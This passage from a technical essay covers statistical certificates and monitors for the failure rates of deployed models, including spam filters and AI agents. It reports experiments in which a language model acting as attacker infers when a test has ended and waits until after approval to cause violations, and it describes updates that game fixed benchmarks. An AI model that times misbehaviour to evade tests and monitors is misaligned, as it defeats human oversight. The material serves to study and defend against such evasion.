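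Let $p$ be the event rate without an attack, $v$ the higher rate under attack, and $n$ the number of uninspected trials that approval permits. If the test approves unattacked systems with probability at least $1-\gamma$, the attacker causes, on average, at least

$$n\,(v-p)\,(1-\gamma)$$

more events than would have occurred otherwise. For 10,000 messages, a rise from 0.1% to 5% and an approval rate of 95%, this comes to about 466 extra failures.

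The formula doesn't contain $q$, $\beta$ or the length of the test, so the test affects the excess only through how often it approves sound systems. A test that approves nothing reduces the excess to zero, but then no system goes into service. Changing the test therefore can't remove the excess while preserving the approval rate. A stricter test supports a stronger claim about the test period but needs more trials. At a reference rate of 45%, ruling out a rise of one percentage point takes about 22,942 trials on average, while Singh's experiments allotted 40.

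The earlier example of two streams with the same past uses the same idea to show that a log cannot bound the next step's risk. Singh also gives the size of the loss and, for the betting test, proves that waiting is the attacker's best strategy. The proof assumes that an attack affects only the current trial and that the attacker can switch it on and off without limit or penalty.

A system can pass with a high event rate even if its behaviour never changes. One robot experiment uses $p_0=22.5\%$ and $q=88\%$. With these settings, the test eventually approves any system with a constant event rate of up to about 58%. Singh describes this $q$ as a diagnostic setting and does not propose it as a safety threshold.

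### Experiments on approved systems

The experiments show that the gap between test and deployment can occur in working software. They used simulated tasks with cooperating robots and recorded an event when the planned distance between robots fell below a set threshold, which does not imply a collision. The system was approved after three trials without an event. Of the 36 valid trials after approval, 34 produced one.

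A second experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out tasks with software tools, here in a simulated bank. Singh ran 48 separate tests, all of which ended in approval, and continued each in two branches. Both branches had the same four tasks, but the attack was active in only one. The active branches had 96 violations in 192 tasks. The inactive branches had none in 191 tasks, and one more task timed out. If the timeout counts as a violation, the active branches averaged 1.98 more violations per four tasks than the inactive ones, with a 95% interval from 1.67 to 2.29.

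The theorem assumes that the attacker can see the approval, which a provider might try to hide. In a third experiment, a language model decided when to attack and received only a noisy signal about whether the test was over. Its stated probability that approval had already happened averaged 0.07 during the test and 0.74 afterwards. With an uninformative signal, the averages were 0.14 and 0.49. The model committed 2.07 violations per run of eight tasks with the noisy signal, compared with 1.41 with the uninformative one. However, some outcomes were missing, and if all of them are counted against the hypothesis that the noisy signal increases violations, the difference shrinks from 0.67 to 0.28 and its interval includes zero. The evidence that the noisy signal increases violations is therefore weaker than the evidence that the model could infer the end of the test.

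### Stopping permanently after an alarm

Singh addresses the problem by continuing to monitor the system and permanently withdrawing approval after an alarm. The monitor is a betting alarm that splits one unit of starting capital evenly among $n$ bets, each on a different event rate between $p_0$ and 1. If a system's conditional event rate never exceeds $p_0$, the monitor stops it with probability at most $\alpha$.

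A second guarantee concerns the number of events $K_t$ up to step $t$, where $t$ is the step at which the system stops or, if there is no alarm, step $n$. For $n\ge8$,

$$K_t-p_0t\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac n2\left(\ln\frac n\alpha+\frac{1-p_0}{4p_0}\right)}+1 .$$

The proof uses the fact that the total wealth is below $1/\alpha$ before an alarm. Each bet began with $1/n$ coins, so none has grown by a factor of more than $n/\alpha$. The bet closest to the observed rate $\hat p=K_t/t$ has grown by a factor of nearly $\exp(t\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat p\|p_0))$, so $t\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat p\|p_0)$ can't exceed the expression in the large brackets. Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{kl}(\hat p\|p_0)\ge2(\hat p-p_0)^2$, then bounds the excess count. The final 1 accounts for the event that triggers the alarm.

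This guarantee holds on every possible sequence of outcomes and involves no probability, so an attacker cannot get round it even if they know the monitor's rule and current wealth. The limit comes from counting events and stopping when there are too many.

The formula is very loose for rare failures. With $n=10{,}000$, $p_0=0.1\%$ and $\alpha=0.05$, it allows more than 1,100 failures above the reference. Calculating the monitor's wealth directly shows that the alarm comes by the 27th failure, so a spammer can cause at most 27 failures in 10,000 messages, compared with about 10 on average without an attack. If nobody could withdraw the approval, a 5% risk would produce about 500 failures.

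Singh also tested the monitor live in the simulated bank, with 48 runs of 24 tasks in each condition. A language model again played the attacker, with access to the monitor's exact rule and, before every task, its current wealth. For comparison, a second monitor bet on a single event rate of 50%.

| Condition | Runs stopped | Tasks executed per run | Violations per run | Violations per executed task |
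|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, no monitor | 0 of 48 | 24.00 | 12.00 | 0.50 |
| Attack, many bets | 45 of 48 | 12.21 | 3.81 | 0.31 |
| Attack, single bet | 38 of 48 | 16.69 | 4.71 | 0.28 |
| No attack, both monitors | 0 of 48 | 24.00 | 0 | 0 |

The monitor with many bets cut violations by 68%, but the system also executed only half the tasks. At the unmonitored rate of one violation per two tasks, the 12.21 tasks it executed would have produced about 6.1 violations. By this rough calculation, stopping accounts for about 5.9 of the 8.2 violations avoided, and the other 2.3 were avoided because the attacker attacked in 68% of tasks instead of 99%. The monitor with a single bet had fewer violations per executed task but more in total, because it let runs continue for longer.

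This result does not come from the general formula, which allows up to 13 violations for 24 tasks at the experiment's reference rate of 5%, more than the average without a monitor. Singh's exact calculation gives 5.62 expected violations for the best possible attacker, assuming that half of all attacks succeed. The language model caused fewer. All of these figures come from one author's experiments with a small model on a single benchmark, and Singh has not released the code or the records of individual runs.

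Unlike approval alone, monitoring with permanent revocation therefore limits the number of recorded failures whatever the attacker's strategy, including waiting until the filter is approved. This limit is useful only when each failure does limited damage and the provider learns of it promptly. A limit of 27 offers no protection if one failure is catastrophic. If users report failures 1,000 messages late, up to 1,000 more can follow the one that should have stopped the filter.

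Short deployments also give the monitor little time to raise an alarm. When Singh replayed it on 48 recorded runs of only four tasks each, violations fell from 2.00 to 1.56 per run, and 23 runs ended before any alarm.

An attacker can also stay below the reference rate. If the provider sets $p_0$ at 1% to avoid false alarms while the filter's normal risk is 0.1%, a spammer who keeps the risk just under 1% adds about 90 failures per 10,000 messages, with at most a 5% chance of ever triggering the alarm. A spammer who instead wants the filter switched off needs at most 27 successes. The guarantee against false alarms doesn't protect the provider in that case, because the alarm is justified.

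The provider must also keep the filter off, because each restart with a fresh coin lets the spammer cause up to 27 more failures. Ten restarts raise the limit from 27 to 297.

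## Data shaped by the model's own actions

Spammers adapt to a filter to defeat it, and ordinary users adapt to the models they use without any hostile aim. The certificate stays valid in both cases because the risk at each step is conditional on the history, which the deployed version helped to create. For the deployed version, the certificate is an audit of what happened. For any other version, it bounds the failure rate on inputs that arrived while the deployed version was answering.

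Suppose the e-mail provider also offers an assistant that carries out written requests, such as finding an old invoice or drafting a reply. The assistant has two versions, and both always succeed on easy requests. On hard requests, version A fails 20% of the time and version B fails 10% of the time. When the provider deploys A, users learn to keep to simple tasks, and only 5% of requests are hard. When it deploys B, users become more ambitious, and 40% of requests are hard.

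| Failure rate of | on requests that arrive with A in service | on requests that arrive with B in service |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1% | 8% |
| Version B | 0.5% | 4% |

B fails half as often as A on either set of requests, but switching from A to B raises the failure rate users face from 1% to 4%.

Suppose the provider has logged 10,000 requests with A in service, and A failed on 100 of them. The provider replays the same requests to B, which fails on 50. At $s=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, A's certificate is 1.6%. With a KL term of 5 for choosing B among many candidates, B's certificate is 0.91%. Both certificates are correct, but B's covers only its retrospective risk, meaning its expected failure rate on the requests that arrived while A was in service. After the switch, B's failure rate is more than four times its certified figure.

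### The model that shapes the data and the model that is scored

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In one of their examples, a bank charges a customer a high interest rate because it expects a default, and the high rate makes the default more likely. They describe such effects with a distribution map $\mathcal D$, where $\mathcal D(\theta)$ is the distribution of the data that results from deploying model $\theta$. Their decoupled performative risk has two arguments, the model that shapes the data and the model that is scored:

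$$\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta')=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\left[\ell(\theta',z)\right].$$

The performative risk $\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta)$ is the risk of a model on the data that its own deployment produces. In the example, B's certificate bounds $\mathrm{DPR}(A,B)=0.5\%$, while users will face $\mathrm{PR}(B)=4\%$. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, write the performative risk as a sum:

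$$\mathrm{PR}(B)=\underbrace{\mathrm{DPR}(A,B)}_{0.5\%}+\underbrace{\mathrm{PR}(B)-\mathrm{DPR}(A,B)}_{3.5\%}.$$

The log from A's time in service contains evidence about the first term only. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing the first term learning and reducing the second steering. Steering can make a model look safer without improving it. Suppose A handled hard requests so slowly that users almost stopped sending them, and their share of all requests fell from 5% to 1%. A's failure rate would drop from 1% to 0.2%, and a certificate for A would correctly reflect the drop.

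Retraining on the latest log doesn't close the gap. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data it induces itself, and performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. B is stable because it fails on 4% of its own requests, while A would fail on 8% of them. A is optimal, with a performative risk of 1%. A provider who always switches to the version with the better record on the current log will move from A to B and stay there, and B's log won't show that the switch quadrupled the failure rate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, also stress that stable models can be far from optimal.

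In another example by Perdomo and colleagues, repeated retraining never converges. The model is a single number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared difference between $\theta$ and the outcome. The outcome is always 0 if $\theta\ge\frac12$ and always 1 otherwise. While $\theta=1$ is deployed, every outcome is 0, so $\theta=0$ has zero loss on the logged data. After 1,000 steps, the certificate for $\theta=0$ would be 0.58%, with a KL term of $\ln2$ for choosing between the two versions. Once $\theta=0$ is deployed, every outcome becomes 1 and its loss is 100% at every step.

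Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model close to an optimal one if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data change little enough when the model changes. They assume that $\mathcal D$ never changes, so deploying the same model at different times produces the same distribution. This assumption fails if users behave differently because they remember how the assistant behaved last month.

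### Streams that remember earlier actions

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, allow for such memory. In their setting a player chooses an action $X_t$ in each round, and the loss $f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)$ may depend on all of the player's actions so far. The usual regret compares the player's total loss with

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y),$$

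which is the loss of a fixed action $y$ on the history that the player's own actions produced. Policy regret compares it with

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y),$$

the loss if the player had chosen $y$ from the start. The first comparison, they point out, describes an impossible situation in which the opponent reacts to one sequence of actions while the player secretly plays another. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise finds no natural interpretation for the usual regret against an opponent who adapts.

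B's certificate describes the same impossible situation, in which B answers the requests but users respond as if A had. Over 10,000 requests, A fails 100 times. B would have failed 50 times on the same requests, so the provider's regret is 50 failures. If B had been in service all along, it would have failed 400 times, so using A avoided 300 failures.

The retrospective figure can also be far too high. Arora and colleagues construct an opponent that sets every later loss according to the player's first action. If the player starts with one particular action, every later loss is 1 whatever the player does, and otherwise every later loss is 0. After the bad first action, all actions have equally poor records, so the usual regret is zero, but a different first action would have avoided nearly all of the loss. A provider in this position would compute certificates near 100% for both A and B,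 although B would never have failed if it had been in service from the first day. Arora and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can keep its policy regret small against every opponent with unlimited memory.

If the losses depend only on the last $m$ actions, the algorithm can limit the effects of earlier choices by holding each choice for a block of more than $m$ rounds. Choices from earlier blocks can then affect only the first $m$ rounds of each block. This slows learning. For example, an algorithm with regret proportional to $\sqrt T$ would have policy regret proportional to $T^{2/3}$ when run in blocks.

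The provider can run a trial on the same principle. Suppose users need 1,000 requests to get used to a new version. The provider puts B in service for 5,000 requests and counts only the last 4,000, which include about 160 failures. At $s=0.3$ the certificate is 4.9%, and it bounds B's average risk on the requests users send while B is in service. The trial exposes users to up to 200 failures, and the provider must know in advance how long users take to adapt.

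### Assumptions about how users will respond

Instead of running a trial, the provider can make an assumption about how deployment will change the data. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev and Baltadzhiev, 2025) studies classifiers whose deployment shifts the data in a known way, and uses the original data to construct an unbiased estimate of the risk on the shifted data. In the example, a provider who knew that B would raise the share of hard requests from 5% to 40% could give each hard request in A's log a weight of 8 and each easy one 0.63, and would get B's true rate of 4%.

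How the data will respond to a model is rarely known before the first deployment. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) recommends estimating the shift a model will cause from the shifts that earlier deployments caused. This requires a record of several deployments, and the next version must affect users in much the same way as the previous ones.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, need only a cap on the response. They adjust a single threshold $\lambda$, which for the assistant could be the confidence below which it hands a request to a person. Higher thresholds are safer, and the process starts at a value where the loss is zero. In each round, the method draws a fresh sample of data produced by the current threshold $\lambda_{t-1}$ and moves to the lowest $\lambda$ that satisfies

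$$\hat R(\lambda_{t-1},\lambda)+c+\tau\,(\lambda_{t-1}-\lambda)\le\text{target}.$$

Here $\hat R(\lambda_{t-1},\lambda)$ is the average loss of threshold $\lambda$ on that sample, and $c$ allows for sampling error. The last term, which Li and colleagues call the performativity guard, allows for the change in the data the new threshold will cause. If $\tau$ exceeds the true sensitivity of the losses to the threshold, then with high probability every deployed threshold has a risk below the target on the data it produces.

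The guard keeps steps small. With a target of 5%, $c$ set to one percentage point and $\tau=0.5$, the first step can lower the threshold by at most 0.08, even if the log contains no failures at any threshold. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the true sensitivity is typically unknown and suggest using domain knowledge to choose $\tau$. If users respond more strongly than $\tau$ allows, the guarantee no longer applies.

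### Random routing and importance weights

So far, the provider could test a new version by replaying old requests. This is easy for a spam filter, because the provider can check any filter's output against the message's correct label. But for the assistant, the provider may learn only whether the response the user received succeeded.

The provider can estimate the missing scores by sending each request to B with probability $q$ and to A otherwise, and logging $q$. If B serves the request and its loss is $\ell$, its estimated loss at that step is $\ell/q$. If A serves the request, B's estimated loss is 0. The estimate is unbiased because B's loss is counted with probability $q$ and weighted by $1/q$. This is a case of importance weighting, which multiplies each logged loss by the probability that the new version would have taken the logged action, divided by the old system's probability of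 taking it.

The routing probability may change from step to step and depend on the history, because the errors of the estimate still form a martingale. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* assumes that these probabilities are known. The method also needs overlap, meaning the old system must have had some chance of taking every action the new version might take. If A always answered alone, no weighting can recover the outcomes of B's answers.

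When some actions are rare, their weights are large and the bounds loosen. *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Martingales and Multiarmed Bandits* bounds the error for actions with a fixed expected reward, a condition that rules out drift. Let $\hat R_t(\rho)$ be the weighted estimate and $q_{\min}$ the smallest probability that any action has had so far. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all $t$ and $\rho$ at once,

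$$\left|R(\rho)-\hat R_t(\rho)\right|\le\frac{1}{q_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+3\ln(t+1)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2t}} .$$

The provider can instead apply the reference bound to the weighted losses, rescaled to $[0,1]$ as under covariate shift. The table compares the two methods for 10,000 requests, on which B fails at its expected rate of 0.5%. The KL term is $\ln2$, and the reference bound uses $s=1$.

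| Share of requests sent to B | Requests B serves | 2011 bound | Weighted reference bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 8.4% | 0.91% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 40% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 100 | above 100% | 6.6% |

Like the Hoeffding-type bounds, the 2011 bound allows for the largest possible variance. According to the survey, existing PAC-Bayes regret bounds for bandits are loose because they rely on similarly loose variance bounds.

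One rare action can also affect the 2011 bound permanently. If the provider sends each request to B with probability 50% but lowers this to 1% at a single step, the factor $1/q_{\min}$ rises from 2 to 100 and stays there. A second theorem in the same paper instead uses the root mean square of the inverse probabilities, which here is 2.24 after 10,000 steps.

Haddouche and Sakhi (2026), in *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing*, remove the minimum probability from the bound. They study a policy that is repeatedly retrained and redeployed, and they reward successes instead of counting failures. Each success with weight $1/q$ enters their estimate as $\frac1\lambda\ln(1+\lambda/q)$, which reduces the influence of very large weights. At $\lambda=0.01$, a weight of 2 becomes 1.98 and a weight of 100 becomes 69. The resulting bound holds for all rounds and all posteriors at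 once, but it is loose for rare failures. With 10% of requests sent to B, it gives a failure rate of at most 9%, compared with 1.4% in the table, because it allows for random variation in the weights of some 1,000 successes.

The main theorem assumes that requests come from one fixed distribution, which rules out users whose requests change in response to the assistant. An extension allows the requests to change in any way. It scores each new policy on the requests that arrived while its predecessor was in service and bounds the average score over rounds, so B is again scored on A's requests.

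### Why weighting one step at a time is not enough

If the provider sends 10% of requests to B at random, each user gets B about once in ten requests, so their habits hardly change and about 5% of requests remain hard. The weighted estimate for B is unbiased, and its certificate of 1.4% is valid. Yet B fails on 4% of requests after full deployment, because the weights correct for the action at each step but not for the history before it.

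To learn from the same log how users would behave with B alone, the provider would have to look at users whose requests all happened to go to B and multiply together the weights of those requests. If habits depend on the last 10 requests, only one run of 10 in 1,024 goes entirely to B when B receives half of the requests. When B receives 10%, one in 10 billion does. The same difficulty arises within a single task. If the assistant takes 50 steps, and at each step the old version had a 90% chance of choosing the action the new version would take, only 0.5% of the logged tasks follow the new version's path to the end.

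Assigning users instead of requests avoids the long products. If 10% of users, picked at random, use B for the whole trial, each user has only one routing probability, however many requests they send. The group develops its own habits, and if 40 of 1,000 of its requests fail, the certificate is 6.7%, which is above B's true failure rate of 4%. But a trial among existing users misses any hard requests from new customers, whom B's reputation would attract only after a full launch.

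### Labels that depend on the action

The model's actions can also determine which outcomes the provider sees. Users report spam that reaches their inbox, but they rarely notice a legitimate message that the filter has blocked. Banks have the same problem with loans, since a rejected applicant has no loan to repay or default on.

Suppose the filter delivers 7,000 of 10,000 messages and blocks the other 3,000. The delivered messages include 7 pieces of spam, all of which users report, and the blocked ones include 30 legitimate messages that nobody notices are missing. The filter's error rate is 0.37%, but the log contains only the 7 reported errors, so the certificate is 0.16%.

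As in the earlier example where users reported half of all mistakes, the certificate covers only reported errors. Here the bias also depends on the filter's decisions, so it distorts comparisons between filters. A filter that blocked every message would have no reported errors and a certificate of 0.05%. Retraining to minimise the certificate would push a provider towards that filter.

Counting every unchecked message as an error would be safe, but the certificate would be about 41%. It is better to check a random 5% of the blocked messages and give each error found there a weight of 20. The expected number of errors among 150 checked messages would be one or two, and the certificate would be about 1.5%. This is nearly ten times the figure from user reports, but it covers both kinds of error. *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Martingales and Multiarmed Bandits* uses weighted sampling for the same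 purpose, since a sample from one action provides no evidence about another. Its learning algorithm keeps the probability of every action at or above $(Kt)^{-1/4}$, where $K$ is the number of actions. With two actions, this minimum is 8.4% at step 10,000 and 2.7% at step one million.

### Interventions that the certificate triggers

Providers compute certificates to act on them, and each action changes the data that later certificates measure. Timans and colleagues mention production stops and loan refusals as possible responses to an alarm, and they leave safe model updates afterwards to future work. They also cite an argument by van Amsterdam and others that a model which works well should change the world around it, so shifts in the data can be a sign of success.

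The time-uniform proof holds for any intervention by the provider, as it does for any strategy by a spammer, as long as the provider decides on the intervention before the next outcome arrives. But the running average then reflects the combined effect of the model and the interventions.

Suppose B fails on 4% of requests, and human review lowers this to 0.2%. The provider switches review on when the certificate exceeds 1% and off when it falls below. In the long run, the certificate at $s=1$ stays close to 1%, which corresponds to an average risk of 0.63%, so about 11% of requests go through without review. The certificate is correct, but the current risk is always either 4% or 0.2%. If B's risk without review were 10%, the certificate would still settle near 1%, and only the amount of review would change.

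If a provider took the stable 1% as evidence that B no longer needs review and stopped reviewing, all users would return to a risk of 4%. A separate certificate for unreviewed requests prevents this mistake. The gambler bets only at steps for which the provider switched review off beforehand, and the process is still a supermartingale. With 1,000 unreviewed requests and 40 failures, this certificate is 6.7%.

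Some interventions also cut off the evidence that would justify ending them. If a bank responds to an alarm by refusing a group of applicants, it receives no more repayment data about that group. Its certificate can then improve even though the bank learns nothing about whether the refusals are still necessary. The bank can keep collecting that evidence by accepting a few applicants from the group at random.

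Publishing the certificate can change the data stream. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that public economic forecasts become invalid because people act on them. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in 1954 that at least one possible forecast will still come true after publication if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast.

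Suppose users send harder requests when the published failure rate is lower, so that publishing a rate $p$ leads to an actual rate of $4\%-0.6p$. If the provider publishes 1%, the actual rate becomes 3.4%. The two rates match only if the provider publishes 2.5%. A provider who presents a certificate as a forecast therefore has to account for users' response to it.

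## Updating a failure-rate certificate for an AI system in service

The e-mail provider's assistant is an agent, meaning a language model that plans its own steps and acts through software tools. The provider wants to certify the assistant's failure rate and keep recomputing the figure while the assistant is in service. The theorem applies because it requires no stronger assumptions about the assistant's data than about the spam filter's. The difficulties are practical. Severe failures are rare, people can't label every outcome, new versions keep replacing old ones, and simultaneous sessions may fail for the same reason.

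### Rare failures

Suppose the provider wants to certify that the assistant deletes the wrong files in at most 0.01% of requests. If the risk were $p$ at every step, the chance of $n$ labelled requests without a failure would be $(1-p)^n$. This falls to $\delta$ at about

$$n\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p},$$

which is 30,000 requests for $p=0.01\%$ and $\delta=0.05$. The reference bound gives nearly the same number if the provider chooses a large $s$, but a large $s$ also makes every observed failure more expensive. The table shows how many labelled requests the provider needs to certify 0.01%.

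| Failures found | Requests needed, $s=1$ | Requests needed, $s=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47,400 | 30,200 |
| 1 | 63,200 | 80,500 |
| 2 | 79,000 | 130,800 |

The provider has to fix $s$ in advance, so it must guess whether any failures will occur. At $s=5$, one failure raises the bound as much as a KL term of 5 for choosing the version after seeing the data.

The provider can label only a random sample of requests. If it picks 1% of 3 million requests at random and finds no failures in those 30,000, the bound of about 0.01% applies to the average risk over all 3 million, because the random choice doesn't depend on the outcome. But a team that labels 200 requests a day needs 150 days to label 30,000, and the assistant will probably have changed several times by then.

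Stricter targets are out of reach for this method. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents with safety-critical industries and cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate from a clean log alone would take 3 billion hours. Evaluations of agents are far smaller. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) tests how many runs it takes to certify which of several actions best helps an agent recover from a failure. With a gap of 40 percentage points between the actions, 128 runs per action were enough in 97.9% of cases, but with a gap of 6 points, even 512 runs were enough in fewer than 0.1%. The test uses a loose Hoeffding-type bound, but a tighter one would not make up a shortfall of that size.

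Testing a rare failure one step at a time can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose the assistant deletes the wrong files only after four errors in a row, and the provider starts each test session at a checkpoint where the earlier errors have already happened. If each error follows the previous ones at most 10% of the time, all four occur in at most 0.01% of sessions. When the four steps share a 5% chance of a wrong certificate, certifying the 10% limit for one step takes 42 tests without an error, so 168 tests would replace 30,000. This works only if the assistant behaves at an artificial checkpoint as it would after making the errors itself. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies bounds on the chance that an agent completes a multi-step task, cautions that such certificates depend on modelling and transport assumptions that audits do not test. Changing those assumptions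 can change a certified figure substantially.

### Judges that miss failures

Many developers use a second language model to label outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, let one decide whether an agent has broken a rule such as a ban on destructive operations. A judge of this kind makes two types of error. Let $m_i$ be its miss rate at step $i$, the probability that it passes a request that failed, and $f_i$ its false-alarm rate, the probability that it flags a request that succeeded, both given the history. The probability that the judge flags request $i$ is then

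$$g_i=(1-m_i)\,\mu_i+f_i\,(1-\mu_i)\;\ge\;(1-m_i)\,\mu_i .$$

If the miss rate never exceeds some $\bar m<1$, then $\mu_i\le g_i/(1-\bar m)$ at every step. Averaging over the steps gives

$$\bar R_t\le\frac{1}{1-\bar m}\cdot\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^t g_i .$$

The reference bound, applied to the judge's flags, gives an upper limit on the average flag rate. Dividing that limit by $1-\bar m$, where $\bar m$ is the largest share of failures the judge may miss, gives a certificate for the true failure rate. False alarms can make this certificate larger than necessary but not invalid. With 10 flags in 10,000 requests, the certificate for the flag rate is 0.21%. The certificate for the true failure rate is then 0.26% if the judge misses at most 20% of failures, 0.41% if it misses at most 50%, and 2.1% if it misses at most 90%.

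The provider also needs evidence for the judge's miss rate. Suppose the judge misses 5 of 50 known failures. If the provider splits $\delta$ evenly between the miss rate and the flags, the miss rate is at most 25% and the certificate bounds the failure rate at 0.29%. But at a failure rate of 0.1%, people would have to check about 50,000 random requests to find 50 failures. A provider will be tempted to use old or invented failures instead, and then has to assume that the judge misses new failures no more often than those.

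A failure-rate certificate can be misleading if it relies on a language model to judge failures. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that when several layers of a system use the same language model, a single weakness can make them all fail together. A judge built on the same model as the assistant may therefore share its blind spots. The judge's accuracy can also change over time. In *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, Levy and Berger (2026) acknowledge that their auditor, a language model that checks other agents, is vulnerable to the same drift it should detect. If an update raised a judge's miss rate from 20% to 80%, the judge would flag only a quarter as many failures, and the certified failure rate would fall even though users experienced as many failures as before.

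To avoid relying on the judge, the provider can have people check a random share of the requests the judge passed, as with the blocked messages earlier. Suppose people confirm 10 flagged failures among 10,000 requests, then check a random 10% of the rest and find no failures. With a weight of 10 for each checked request, the certificate is 0.63% at $s=1$. This is three times the figure based on the judge's flags alone, but it holds regardless of the judge's accuracy.

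### New releases

Suppose the first 19 releases of the assistant handled 100,000 requests with 100 failures. Release 20, the current one, has handled 1,000 requests with 5 failures, a failure rate five times as high. The provider can continue the certificate in three ways, here with $s=1$ and no KL term.

| Method | What it certifies | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the count over | Average risk that users faced from all 20 releases | 0.17% |
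| Restart the count, $\delta=5\%$ for each release | Average risk of release 20 so far | 1.3% |
| Restart the count, $\delta$ divided among releases | The same, with all releases' certificates correct together at 95% | 2.2% |

The carried-over figure is the incurred certificate from the discussion of deployed versions. It is correct, but release 20 has almost no influence on it. Restarting fixes this but leaves a much smaller sample. If every release gets its own 5% error probability, the chance that at least one of 20 certificates is ever wrong can reach 64%. To keep the total at 5%, the provider can give release $k$ a share of $\delta/(k(k+1))$, as it did earlier for individual steps. Release 20 then has an error probability of about 0.012%, so certifying a failure rate of 0.01% takes about 90,000 failure-free requests instead of 30,000.

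A provider that doesn't restart a certificate after a seemingly minor update can miss a large rise in the failure rate. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, cite a case in which Claude Haiku 3.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5 in an agent that tests hypotheses. The agent's false positive rate on one benchmark rose from 8.2% to 78%, against a target of 10%. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* holds that a new underlying model requires new estimates from fresh logs.

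The provider must also decide what counts as a new version. Sun and colleagues define a version as everything that can change a decision, including the model and its sampling settings, the prompts, tools, code and thresholds. Some of these can change without the provider's involvement, and Levy and Berger list updated model weights, stale search indexes, changed tool interfaces and expired permissions among the ways an agent can degrade when its owner has not touched it. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a paper on when an agent may replace several reasoning steps with a stored shortcut, restarts its test at every announced change, so the test's error probability applies to each period between changes. For unannounced changes, it relies on an alarm like those described earlier.

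### Testing each version before release

Sun and colleagues go further and control the chance of ever releasing a bad version. They study AI analysts, agents that examine data and make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a generic drug delivers its active substance to the body as the original does. They control the Type I error, which here means declaring two products equivalent when they are not.

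Their method, continual validation, works as follows. A developer, who may be the AI analyst itself, proposes an update. The validator freezes the new version and runs it on newly simulated datasets in which the correct answer is always "no". It computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate in each simulated scenario, and releases the version only if every bound is below a limit $\alpha'$. Update $r$ receives an error probability of

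$$\delta_r=\frac{6\,(\delta-\delta_0)}{\pi^2r^2}.$$

These shares add up to $\delta-\delta_0$ over an unlimited number of updates, and $\delta_0$ covers a standard reference analysis. The probability of ever releasing a version with an error rate above $\alpha'$ in a tested scenario is therefore at most $\delta$, however the developer chooses the updates. With $\delta=0.5\%$ and $\alpha'=4.52\%$, each later decision in those scenarios has an error probability of at most 5%, because the chance of having released a bad version adds no more than half a percentage point.

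Fresh data matter because developers see the test results and adapt to them. Sun and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an update copies the reference analysis on every stored test case and answers "yes" to everything else. This update would pass a fixed benchmark even though its true error rate is 100%.

In two experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten updates in a row, and the researchers repeated each experiment 20 times for every rule. The table shows the share of runs in which a rule released at least one version with an error rate above 5%.

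| Rule for accepting an update | Drug equivalence | Product A/B tests |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 60% |
| Accept if performance improves | 100% | 95% |
| Test on a fixed benchmark | 20% | 0% |
| Choose from a menu validated in advance | 0% | 0% |
| Continual validation | 0% | 0% |

The menu was safe but restrictive. Analysts using it reached 52% and 80% of the statistical power (the ability to detect real effects) of an analyst who always picked the best valid update, compared with 82% and 96% under continual validation. In one run, continual validation rejected a proposal to check the A/B data daily, which would have raised the error rate to 17%. The developer responded with a rule that allowed an early launch only when the evidence was very strong.

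This simulation-based guarantee complements a running certificate but can't replace it, because it covers real cases only if they follow one of the simulated scenarios. In the drug experiment, released versions stayed within 5% in at least 666 of 690 scenarios that the validator hadn't used. The exceptions reached 5.8% and involved volunteers whose decision to drop out depended on their measurements.

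Validation also requires many simulations. By the paper's formula, a version with a true error rate one percentage point below $\alpha'$ has a 95% chance of passing its first validation if the validator simulates about 24,000 datasets per scenario. The tenth update needs about 41,000 per scenario for the same chance. In the experiments, ordinary code made the final calculations, so the researchers could skip most calls to the language model. An assistant that has to run in full each time would need nearly a million sessions per release to cover 40 scenarios.

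### Sessions that fail together

Suppose the assistant handles requests in batches of 100 simultaneous sessions that all use the same calendar service. In one batch out of 1,000, the service returns corrupted data and all 100 sessions fail, while no sessions fail in the other batches. Each request on its own has a failure rate of 0.1%.

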